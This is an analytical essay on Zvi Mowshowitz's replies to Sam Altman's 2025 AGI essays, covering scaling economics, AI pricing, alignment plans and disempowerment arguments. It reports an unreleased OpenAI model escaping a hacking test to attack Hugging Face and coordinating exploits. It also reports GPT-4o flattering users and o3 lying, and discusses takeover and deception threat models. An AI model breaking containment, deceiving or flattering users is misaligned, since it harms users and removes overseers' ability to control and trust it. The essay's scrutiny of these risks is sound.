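# Zvi Mowshowitz's responses to Sam Altman's essays on AGI

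## What did Altman write, and how did Mowshowitz answer?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In the first half of 2025, he published three short essays on his personal blog about his expectations for artificial intelligence: *Reflections* in January, *Three Observations* in February and *The Gentle Singularity* in June. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI full-time on his own blog, answered each one the same month, quoting and replying to one passage at a time. The two men agree more than the tone of the replies suggests, since both take seriously the prospect that AI will soon overtake people at most mental work. They disagree about what will happen to people then and whether Altman is being honest with his readers.

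In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "a weakly defined term" and uses it for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He adds in a footnote that he does not mean to reinterpret the definitions in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, its users or humanity want. These groups can want different things, so the dispute is partly about whose wishes should count.

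### The two writers

Altman co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Its board fired him by video call in November 2023, but he was back in charge within days. By January 2025 ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users, and that October OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company. The essays are personal in form, but Altman shifts from "I" in *Reflections* to a corporate "we" in the later two, and he thanks three colleagues for reviewing drafts of *Three Observations*. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In September 2024 Mowshowitz contrasted that sentence with Altman's milder language of that year.

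Mowshowitz is a commentator whose "five-plus long posts a week" are the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle, according to the notes for *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution. The front page of his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, lists twelve posts for 9 to 24 April 2026, one for every working day. At that pace, it seems fair to read his replies as quick reactions. He has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety projects, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. He writes in *OpenAI #16* (2026) that he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals, to avoid bias, but he holds a larger than usual stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, which he disclosed in *OpenAI Shows Us The Money* (2025).

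Mowshowitz's main fear is loss of control, a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In *AI #83: The Mask Comes Off*, Mowshowitz (2024) objects to the common argument that humanity will be fine because a catastrophe would need certain special conditions and nobody has proved that they will hold. He puts the burden of proof on those who say humanity will be fine. He argues that things that are not human will seek resources and rearrange the world to get them. People depend on many details of how the world is arranged now, and nothing keeps those details in place unless somebody makes sure of it, so survival requires something specific to go right. In his view, it wouldn't help if the AI systems failed to cooperate, because a conflict between them would consume even more of what people need. If AI does become smarter than humans, he cannot see how anyone puts the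 risk in single-digit percentages "with a straight face".

Mowshowitz also worries about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence little by little as AI takes over economic and political roles, without any single takeover. Much of his disagreement with Altman comes from their different starting points. Altman's favourite comparison, the long history of useful tools, will seem irrelevant to someone who starts from Mowshowitz's premises, while the outcome Mowshowitz expects by default will seem far-fetched to someone who starts from that history.

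### The essays

*Reflections*, which Altman posted on 6 January 2025, is mostly a memoir of OpenAI that covers the launch of ChatGPT, his firing and the company's growth. Near the end, he writes that he is confident OpenAI knows how to build AGI as it has traditionally understood the term. He also says that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may "join the workforce" during 2025, and that the company is beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. On safety, he defends iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing systems step by step so that the company and society learn from each.

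*Three Observations* followed on 9 February. Altman begins by saying that people build tools, that each generation adds to the last one's work, and that AGI is in one sense the next of these tools. In another sense, he finds it hard not to say that this time is different, because he can now imagine a world in which people cure all diseases and have far more time with their families.

Altman's three observations are about economics. He writes that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of further intelligence rises so steeply that he sees no reason for investment to stop growing. He bases the first claim on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data devoted to it.

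Altman then asks readers to imagine a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks up to a couple of days long. It won't have the biggest ideas and will need a lot of supervision. He asks them to imagine a million of these agents, and the same in every field of knowledge work. He thinks AI may resemble the transistor economically, which spread into almost everything and which hardly anybody thinks about. He expects daily life in 2025 to be much like it was in 2024, but in the long run he expects much faster science, cheaper goods and perhaps more expensive land.

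The last part is about policy. Altman wants to lean towards "individual empowerment", and he sees authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations as the other likely path. He worries that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and is open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a share of computing power for running AI. He hopes that by 2035 anyone will be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as the whole world had in 2025.

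*The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June, is the most dramatic of the three. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a singularity is a period in which AI drives technical change faster than people can foresee or follow. Altman argues that the process is under way but hardly feels like anything, since robots do not walk the streets and people still die of disease. He says the least likely part of the work, finding the insights behind OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3, is over. He gives dated forecasts for 2025 to 2027 and expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

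The middle of the essay describes self-reinforcing processes. Researchers can use AI to speed up AI research, which Altman calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. The present form is larval because AI systems do not yet update their own code without human involvement. He also writes that revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and that robots may soon build other robots. As data centre construction becomes automated, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity.

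Altman thinks people will adapt. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also expects the world to grow rich quickly enough to consider policies that were never possible before. He adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs are fake. For those living through it, he writes, "the singularity happens bit by bit". He turns to what he calls serious challenges only towards the end, where he proposes solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He closes by hoping that humanity will pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully".

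### How the replies work

Mowshowitz quotes a paragraph or two of Altman's essay, answers it, often adds what other people have posted on social media, and puts a joke in the heading. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), for example, he responds to Altman's claim that in the most important ways "the 2030s may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz points to the word "may", then says the claim sets a low bar, because people in 1000 BCE did all those things too. "This is essentially asserting that people in the 2030s will be alive," he writes. "Well, I hope so!"

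It's a good line, and fair to the sentences Mowshowitz quotes. But he leaves out the next paragraph, where Altman says that in other, "still-very-important" ways the 2030s are likely to be wildly different from any earlier time. This makes Altman's forecast seem tamer than it was, at least until later in the reply, where Mowshowitz quotes him on the wonders of 2035.

Some of Mowshowitz's other cuts also make Altman look more complacent than he was. One removes his remark that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm. Another, marked by an ellipsis, removes his concession that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and Mowshowitz then argues at length that Altman has not thought through what superintelligence would do to jobs. Mowshowitz does tell readers at the top that the essay is short and probably worth reading in full. The missing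 lines also don't answer his main question of what happens to people once they are no longer the most capable agents around.

In *Three Observations*, Altman expects "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety that will be unpopular". Mowshowitz restates this as a declaration that OpenAI will push on to AGI against the public's overwhelming wishes, because otherwise China wins. That paraphrase may mislead readers. Altman mentions authoritarian governments but never China, and "limitations" sounds more like restrictions that users would resent, though "major decisions" is vague enough to leave some room for the darker interpretation. Mowshowitz also introduces the passage as a warning not to worry about AI safety, which is harsher than Altman's sentence, since it also says that OpenAI never wants to be reckless.

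### The sequence, 2024 to 2026

The exchange began before the three essays of 2025. When Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024, Mowshowitz responded with a few paragraphs in that week's news roundup, *AI #83*. He welcomed the optimism but thought Altman was treating the nature of intelligence "fundamentally unseriously" by assuming throughout that AI would remain a tool. He also mistakenly credited Altman with predicting AGI "within a few thousand days". Altman's word was superintelligence, as quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes on the essay, which makes the forecast much bolder, even though Altman qualified it with "it is possible".

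Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #10*, published in January 2025, covers Altman's *Reflections* and an interview Altman had given to Bloomberg. Most of the post is about Altman's firing in 2023. Altman told Bloomberg that he had not been sneaky with the board, and Mowshowitz says that he clearly had been. On safety and existential risk, Mowshowitz finds only two sentences in the essay worth quoting, one on gradual release and one on alignment research, and writes, "The silence is deafening." He still guesses that gradual release has on balance been good for safety so far.

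Mowshowitz's February reply, the first part of *The Mask Comes Off: A Trio of Tales*, is the angry one. He calls Altman's *Three Observations* a "cartoon villain speech". Altman had written that, technically speaking, the road ahead looks fairly clear, and Mowshowitz accuses him of lying. He seems angriest that Altman never mentions loss of control, even to dismiss it.

Four months later, Mowshowitz opens by thanking Altman for publishing *The Gentle Singularity* and says that it "contained much that was good" before "tearing into various passages". His verdict is not much kinder, since he calls the essay "basically wish fulfillment". His tone is more polite, but Altman's content had also changed somewhat, and in June he at least put alignment first in his plan. Mowshowitz also finds something to praise in his September 2024 and January 2025 posts, so the February post looks more like a bad-tempered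 exception than evidence that his tone softened over time.

Altman's next essay on the subject, *Abundant Intelligence*, appeared on 23 September 2025. Altman wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. Without enough computing power, he warns, the world might have to choose between curing cancer and giving every student a tutor. Mowshowitz mentions the essay in a single sentence of *OpenAI Shows Us The Money*, a post about Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and this time did not reply line by line. On the choice between cancer and education, he says that computing power involves trade-offs, like any other limited resource.

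Mowshowitz returned to *The Gentle Singularity* in April 2026, in *OpenAI #16*, while discussing a long *New Yorker* profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow and Marantz write that in the essay Altman replaced "existential terror with ebullient optimism", and Mowshowitz calls their passage a good summary of how Altman had changed. He also thinks Altman stayed candid about the dangers for longer than was good for business, but allows that Altman may have been following incentives all along, because OpenAI depended on employees who believed it was an especially noble place to work.

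On 26 April, Altman (2026) returned to the subject in *Our principles*, on OpenAI's website. He still ranks iterative deployment among the most important things the company has figured out, but says it is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He also expects periods when the company will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious alignment or safety problems before going further. He made neither point so plainly in his 2025 essays. The first is close to what Mowshowitz told him in January 2025, that shipping products and learning from them would not be enough, though Altman gives no sign of having him in mind.

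## Do Altman's three claims about scaling hold up?

Altman bases his optimism on three economic observations, about how much intelligence a given budget buys, how quickly the price falls, and what the intelligence is worth. If all three hold, spending on AI can keep growing for as long as somebody can raise the money. Mowshowitz gives each only a few sentences in his February reply and mostly doesn't dispute them. They deserve a closer check, because Altman's one worked example is wrong and he gives no number for the claim his argument depends on most.

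### Intelligence as the log of resources

The resources Altman means in *Three Observations* are mainly data, computing power ("compute") for training, and compute for inference, or running the finished model. If intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of these resources, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying them by the same factor. For example, if raising spending from $1 million to $10 million adds one unit of intelligence, the next unit requires raising it to $100 million, and the one after that to $1 billion. Altman presents this as good news because the gains are "continuous and predictable".

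The results of scaling are predictable, at least for some measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that it had accurately forecast the model's final loss, a measure of prediction error, from models trained with 10,000 times less compute. It had also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems, but said that some abilities were still hard to predict.

The philosopher Toby Ord is much less impressed by the same kind of curve. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), published four weeks before Altman's essay, he works through the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020. Loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so halving it took roughly a million (2^20) times the compute. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again. Computer scientists usually take it as a bad sign when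 a method needs exponentially more resources for steady gains. On the figures Ord uses, better algorithms cut the compute needed by about a factor of three each year. This lowers the whole curve, but each step up still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last one. He calls the result "poor but predictable scaling".

Altman and Ord don't really disagree about the facts here. (A power law isn't quite a logarithm, though Altman qualified his claim with "roughly".) Whether to be impressed depends on how much each step is worth, and Altman doesn't address that in his first observation. Mowshowitz may mean this when he replies that we learn less from the point than we might think, even if we accept it in full, but he doesn't elaborate. Scaling laws describe quantities like loss, and nobody has a unit of intelligence, so Altman has to supply the link between the two himself. It's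 also unclear whether one more unit would mean slightly better essays or a system that can run a research project alone.

Altman also adds together resources that may behave differently. Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, needs about 10,000 times more compute to match what 100 times more inference provides. If so, much of the recent progress has to be paid for again every time somebody uses the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. Altman's next observation is also that this cost falls fast.

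### The price of a given level of AI

Altman says that the price of using AI falls tenfold each year and that lower prices lead to much more use. As an example, he says the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He compares the tenfold yearly fall with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year.

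The price per token did not fall as much from GPT-4 to GPT-4o as Altman claimed. OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 when it came out in May 2024, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. OpenAI later cut those prices to $2.50 and $10, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s GPT-4o updates*. A smaller model, released that July at 15 and 60 cents according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), comes close to the drop Altman described.

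| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fall since GPT-4 (input, output) | Fall that tenfold a year implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6-fold, 4-fold | 15-fold |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold, 100-fold | 22-fold |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | 12-fold, 6-fold | 25-fold |

The two price falls for GPT-4o mini average 150-fold, so Altman may have named the wrong model. Mowshowitz doesn't question the example. Neither model illustrates the rule very well, since GPT-4o's price fell by much less than tenfold a year would imply and GPT-4o mini's by much more. GPT-4o was also a better model than GPT-4, so its price understates how cheap GPT-4's level of ability had become. GPT-4o mini is the fairer comparison. In Epoch AI's data, it answered 48% of a set of hard mathematics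 problems correctly, against 23% for a June 2023 version of GPT-4, though it scored a few points below the original GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Comparing one pair of models isn't enough to settle the general claim anyway. Epoch AI tracked the price of models that reached given scores on six benchmarks over about three years, and fitted a trend to each score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, so Altman's figure is near the bottom of the range. The fastest falls were also the most recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

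Later work found that prices fell more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had used the price per token. This matters because newer "reasoning" models write out long workings before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. The study combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used, then estimated how the cost of reaching a fixed score changed over time. It included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

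For science questions, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For competition mathematics, it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). For software engineering, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it comes from only 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices might not have fallen at all. Strong evidence would matter most for software engineering, because Altman's main example of a coming AI worker is a software engineer.

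Gundlach and colleagues also tried to find out where the savings come from. They restricted the sample to models that anyone can download and run, which leaves less room for profit margins, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. Prices still fell about threefold per year, which they credit to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) later gave this estimate more weight than any of its other measures of efficiency progress.

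Costs have risen, however, for customers who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on these benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This is consistent with Altman's claim, because if tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer needs a hundred times as many, the bill goes up tenfold. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that market prices for tokens dropped about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices of economy models halved every 1.1 years, while flagship models showed almost no trend, because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much on average as the others. Du's tiers don't hold quality fixed, so they don't test Altman's claim directly.

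Ord thinks rising costs could soon matter for whether AI agents replace human workers. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses a chart from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take a person. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work replaced, compared with $120 for a human engineer. But OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, half of which it still failed. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

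Even that may be too strong. Ord notes that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and looked too high. The hourly rate is also inflated, perhaps by a lot, because it comes from dividing the budget on the chart by the length of a typical task. That budget is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and it has to be big enough for the long ones, since the agent's score depends partly on successes at tasks much longer than its typical limit.

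Tenfold a year is therefore a decent round number for knowledge and mathematics, though probably somewhat too high for the period after Altman wrote. Mowshowitz largely accepted it. He expected prices to fall even faster if capabilities kept improving, and to keep falling for a while even if they stalled. Prices did fall faster for the most capable models, with the price of reaching the highest band of scores on science questions falling 31-fold a year. The price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold a year, about what Altman's version of Moore's law would give.

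### What more intelligence is worth

Altman's case for ever-growing investment rests on his third observation, that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature".

Neither he nor Mowshowitz writes out the algebra, but it is short. Let R be the resources spent, I the intelligence they buy and V its value, and suppose for now that value grows exponentially with intelligence, at a rate set by a number a:

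I = log₁₀ R

V = 10^(aI) = R^a

If a is 0.5, spending ten times as much multiplies the value by 3.2, and each further dollar buys less than the one before. If a is 1.5, the same increase multiplies the value by 32, and it makes sense to spend as much as one can borrow. An exponential return on intelligence is therefore not enough to justify ever-growing investment. If a is below 1, the exponential grows too slowly to offset the logarithmic relationship between resources and intelligence in the first observation.

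Altman, though, wrote "super-exponential". Taken literally, this means that value grows faster than any fixed a allows, so it must eventually exceed spending. His conclusion would then follow, but only because he assumed it in choosing that word. Measured scaling laws support his first observation and price lists support his second, but he offers no measurement for the third, which determines whether the spending pays off.

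Mowshowitz says the claim "may or may not be correct", since it is hard to define a linear increase in intelligence. The algebra avoids this problem because intelligence drops out of the final formula. That leaves only money, and one could in principle measure whether ten times the spending brings more than ten times the value.

Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that the value of more intelligence depends on the task. Many jobs require only enough intelligence, and being a genius adds very little. For other tasks, he grants that returns can be super-exponential by any reasonable measure once a system passes some threshold. If so, no single curve relates intelligence to value, and the total depends on how many thresholds lie ahead and how much they are worth. This seems more realistic than Altman's smooth curve, but it doesn't refute him, because if the next threshold is automated scientific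 research, the returns could easily justify the cost.

Physical limits matter too. Altman suggests that in a decade everyone on Earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. Mowshowitz replies that "the atoms for it are simply not locally available". He seems to take "accomplish" more literally than Altman intended, and he admits he can guess the intended meaning. Still, Altman himself forecasts more expensive land, which is what one would expect if intelligence became abundant but physical resources did not.

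Altman also skips a step between value and investment. Investors care about the part of the value they can collect, and his second observation has the price of their product falling tenfold a year. His comparison with the transistor has the same problem. Gains spread that widely would be wonderful for the public, but they are a poor reason for investors to fund data centres. Ord is more careful in *The Scaling Paradox*. He says only that it is entirely possible that financial returns will rise faster than spending, in which case a few companies would each invest as much as they could.

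### Are scientists already two or three times more productive?

Altman comes closer to offering evidence about value in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he writes that "we already hear from scientists" that they are two or three times more productive than before AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked on social media whether their wages shouldn't then be two or three times higher too. He cited "supply and demand" when someone asked why they would be.

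Mowshowitz puts the question to o3-pro, an OpenAI model, and condenses its answer. According to that answer, contracts and institutional rules hold pay in place, and employers keep part of the gain. Wages follow the revenue workers can bargain over rather than their technical output, and both wages and revenue lag years behind a change in technology. Scientists might get a raise of about 10%. Mowshowitz jokes that his own economics had just become several times more productive.

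The answer defeats Hanson's objection. Supply and demand might even push wages down, since doubling every scientist's output could lower the price of each result. But if wages can't be evidence for or against it for years, the claim rests on hearsay. Scientists who volunteer such figures to the head of OpenAI are probably not typical, and they may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. If AI makes half of somebody's work ten times faster and doesn't change the other half, that person becomes only 1.8 times as productive overall.

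*My picture of the present in AI* gives a more careful estimate, though it comes from one observer and covers engineers rather than scientists. At the start of 2026, AI tools helped engineers at AI companies about as much as working 1.4 times faster would have, and at OpenAI and Anthropic this later rose to about 1.6 times. "Engineering" here includes meetings and design decisions as well as writing code. These engineers have some of the best access to AI of anyone. If they had reached only 1.4 times half a year after Altman's essay, it is hard to believe that scientists in general were two or three times as productive in June 2025, although some individuals may well have been.

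### What "socioeconomic value" leaves out

Mowshowitz's last complaint about the three observations is that Altman considers the impact of superintelligence only in terms of socioeconomic value. Altman writes that if the observations continue to hold, "the impacts on society will be significant". Mowshowitz compares this to saying that a nuclear bomb would have a significant impact on an area's nightlife.

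The joke is a little unfair, because Altman had said he was making three observations about the economics of AI, and he kept to that subject. But he also uses them to explain why investment should keep growing exponentially, and losses matter as much as gains in that decision. In Altman's account, more intelligence can only add value, but Mowshowitz thinks it also makes a system a stronger competitor to the people who built it.

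## Do the essays take alignment and risk seriously?

Altman himself warned of this danger in a 2015 blog post. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence could kill everyone without being evil. He thought it more likely that it would care little about people either way and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in his April 2026 post on the *New Yorker* profile. Altman's three 2025 essays contain no similar warning.

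### What Altman stopped saying

Mowshowitz counted two sentences on safety in *Reflections*, but there are two more. Altman writes that OpenAI is committed to advancing its thinking on safety, and near the end he mentions "the need to act with great care". None of the four sentences describes what could go wrong. In *Three Observations*, Altman does name a danger, "loss of autonomy", but he means the loss people would suffer if authoritarian governments used AI against them.

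Altman had been much more open about the risks two years earlier. In May 2023 he signed a one-line statement about the risk of extinction from AI, The New Atlantis reported. When an interviewer asked whether he would push a button to stop AI if there were a 5% chance of it ending the world, he answered, "I would push a button to slow it down." That July, OpenAI announced a "superalignment team" and warned that AGI might lead to human extinction if alignment remained unsolved.

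In January 2025, Bloomberg asked Altman whether his sense of the dangers had evolved, and he replied that he still had roughly the same view of the short-, medium- and long-term risks. Mowshowitz quotes the answer mainly to complain about how little Altman says. But the answer supports the charge of silence better than counting sentences does, because it means Altman hadn't become less worried and left out of the essays something he still believed. The omission is forgivable in *Reflections*, a memoir, but much less so in *The Gentle Singularity*, which is about living through superintelligence.

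Mowshowitz argues that Altman emphasizes or downplays the risks depending on which is useful to him. Mowshowitz notes that in OpenAI's early years, warnings helped persuade Elon Musk to fund a rival to Google and helped recruit researchers, some of whom took large pay cuts. The theory is plausible but hard to test, because almost anything Altman says could serve OpenAI's interests in some way.

OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team is better evidence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, then dissolved the team the following year. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the *New Yorker* that it got 1% to 2%. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that alignment is still one of the company's largest research programmes. Mowshowitz agrees that the work is worth doing, but says it mostly improves the behaviour of present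 and near-future systems. He doesn't see it as a viable strategy for aligning superintelligence.

### Can OpenAI learn safety by releasing products?

The same doubt leads Mowshowitz to argue against relying on iterative deployment. In *Reflections*, Altman calls this gradual release the best way to make AI safe, and in the Bloomberg interview he called it the "only way" to deal with long-term risks. Mowshowitz guesses that the policy has helped so far and grants that it gives people time to adapt. But he argues that it also speeds up the race between companies, and that change in small steps is easy to ignore. His main objection is that nobody can align superintelligent systems mostly by reacting to problems in today's systems.

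He states this belief in that post but barely argues for it, so the rest of this paragraph fills in the reasoning. Learning from releases works when failures appear while they are still small, somebody notices them, and the fix still works on the next system. A superintelligent system might behave well only while humans could correct it, in which case the first failure that mattered would come too late for anyone to learn from it.

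Mowshowitz made two more specific points in August 2026, on the *Pick Your Poison* episode of Cognitive Revolution. One is that customer demand is a poor guide to alignment. He considers GPT-4o badly misaligned because it flattered its users so absurdly, yet a vocal group of them still wants it back. He calls o3 a liar, but people used it anyway because it was smarter than the alternatives.

Some dangers also give less warning than others. Hackers using AI will attack poorly defended targets first, which gives defenders some notice, but a new pathogen either can sustain a pandemic or it can't. Altman seems to recognize this too. In *Our principles* he uses such a pathogen as an example of a risk that no AI company can handle alone, and proposes countermeasures that would work against any pathogen. Preparing for a disaster in this way is different from releasing a model and seeing what goes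 wrong.

By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had also broken out of a test of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had left the test environment connected to the internet, and nobody checked on it for a week. Mowshowitz adds in *AI #181* that OpenAI had trained its models for months while they coordinated exploits through message boards. Gradual release could not have caught any of this, because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

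Even so, the incident partly supports Altman. Mowshowitz says he is both horrified and grateful, because the failure came early and was easy to prevent. Learning from small failures is supposed to work this way. He worries that people will blame it all on incompetence, when to him the important point is that the AI systems tried to do it at all.

### The "unpopular" decisions and the clear road

Mowshowitz was angriest about the mention of "unpopular" safety decisions in *Three Observations*, which he took as a vow to press ahead whatever the public wants. A commenter on his post thought Altman meant measures such as making models refuse requests and keeping the newest ones from the public.

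The wording supports the commenter's reading. Altman introduces the unpopular decisions with "while", as exceptions to his preference for "individual empowerment", and his previous sentence is about trading empowerment off against safety. Restrictions on users fit that contrast, but a decision to build AGI regardless does not, because it is consistent with giving people more AI. The commenter also suspects that Altman wants people to get angry at AI safety instead of at him, but nothing in the sentence shows that.

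Mowshowitz could have made a better complaint about the rest of the passage, where Altman expects to give people more control over the technology as AGI approaches, including by open-sourcing more (publishing models for anyone to download and alter). Anyone who fears loss of control would want limits to tighten as the systems get stronger. Altman moved somewhat towards that view in April 2026, when he wrote that OpenAI may at times have to give up some empowerment for more resilience.

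Mowshowitz calls it a lie when Altman writes that "technically speaking, the road in front of us looks fairly clear." He treats this as a claim to have solved the technical problems, which Altman didn't make. The remark follows several paragraphs about scaling and contrasts the technology with public policy, so Altman most likely means the road to more capable AI. That forecast has held up well. The remark would be false if it were about alignment, which Altman himself listed four months later as a problem still to solve. It is misleading, because a reader could easily take it to cover safety as well, but it isn't good evidence that Altman lied.

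Altman's fear of authoritarian governments deserves more attention than Mowshowitz gave it in February, when he reduced it to a slogan about beating China. A government that can watch everyone and needs few human helpers would be very hard to remove, and spreading AI widely is a reasonable defence. But Altman calls authoritarian control "the other likely path", as if the only alternative to empowered individuals were an all-powerful state. He leaves out the possibility that nobody, including the state, stays in control, and the possibility that companies like his own take control, though in *Our principles* he warns of a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence.

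### Solve alignment, then share superintelligence

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman finally offers a plan, though he says only that the best path "might be something like" it. The first step is to solve alignment, so that people can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems work towards what humanity collectively wants in the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds set by society, which he trusts to learn from its mistakes.

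Mowshowitz replies that Altman says nothing about how to solve alignment, or even that it might be hard. He admits that this wasn't the point of the essay, and a short essay could hardly describe a research programme. But Altman could have said, without any technical detail, what OpenAI would do if it learned to build superintelligence before it learned to align it. The order of his two steps suggests that the company would wait, but he doesn't say so. Step two also makes step one harder, because the alignment would have to withstand use by everyone who gets access, including people who want to remove it.

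Mowshowitz also calls the plan contradictory because he thinks AI systems can't both pursue what everyone collectively wants and give each user freedom. Suppose a user asks for help with an advertising campaign that is legal but misleading. An AI that serves the user will help, but one that serves the collective may refuse. Altman's answer is to give users freedom within "broad bounds". Laws already combine freedom with limits in this way, so "contradictory" seems too strong. But the plan then depends almost entirely on where the bounds are, and Altman doesn't propose any.

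Altman's only example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which predicts what will keep people scrolling and uses it to override their long-term preferences. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works on AI risk, objected that he was most worried about being unable to align superintelligence with any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs an AI safety research group, thought Altman "wildly optimistic" but saw nothing wrong with his alignment target, because anyone who can align a system to a long-term goal can align it to at least one goal. Lifland answered that the example still gives the wrong impression.

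They were both right. Altman's definition of alignment is demanding, and it covers Lifland's worry. His example of a social media feed is much milder, because a feed does more or less what its owners want. Mowshowitz also makes this point, and adds that everyone knows how to build a feed that serves users better and why companies don't. If so, the example is a warning about step two more than step one, since the technical problem is easy and things go wrong anyway because the company gains from the bad version.

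Altman soon faced this problem himself, when OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in September 2025. He wrote that it was easy to imagine such a product becoming an addictive "slop feed", and promised to make significant changes unless most users felt, looking back over six months, that Sora had made their lives better. He also promised that anyone who truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry" could do so. The second promise lets people override the long-term interests that the first protects, which is the conflict Mowshowitz had described.

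His deepest objection is to step two. He asks how anyone could avoid "inevitable gradual disempowerment" if power is spread widely. A company that lets AI make its decisions does better than one that waits for human approval, so its competitors do the same, and governments have similar reasons to follow. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but eventually humans no longer decide much. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent this, because AI systems that faithfully serve their owners would still compete with one another for resources. For this reason, he said on Cognitive Revolution that a 95% chance of alignment would put the chance of doom at 5% or more.

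"Inevitable" is too strong, because voters and owners might keep some decisions for humans even when this has disadvantages, as they already do with juries. But somebody would have to enforce such rules on everyone, which requires the kind of central power that Altman wants to avoid. In the same conversation, Mowshowitz says that concentrating power makes many of these problems easier but leaves some small group in charge, while spreading it leaves nobody in charge. "None of these decisions are good," he says. "All of them sound terrifying." So in step two he objects to Altman writing as if wide distribution had no comparable danger, rather than to Altman's choice of it.

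The remaining complaint is that Altman passes the hard choices to "society". He writes that the sooner the world starts a conversation about the bounds, the better, but Mowshowitz points out that he then declines to start it. Altman's reluctance is partly reasonable, since few people would want the head of an AI company to set the bounds for everyone. Mowshowitz himself offers a defence of Altman's vagueness about policy, which is that people will attack anyone who names a painful trade-off before it is forced on them. But Altman could have made proposals without imposing them.

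OpenAI published proposals in April 2026, including audits of AI systems and plans for containing dangerous ones after their release. Mowshowitz called the document "a PR stunt". He said he would believe OpenAI meant it if the company spent serious money and political capital on such measures instead of on Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes AI regulation.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

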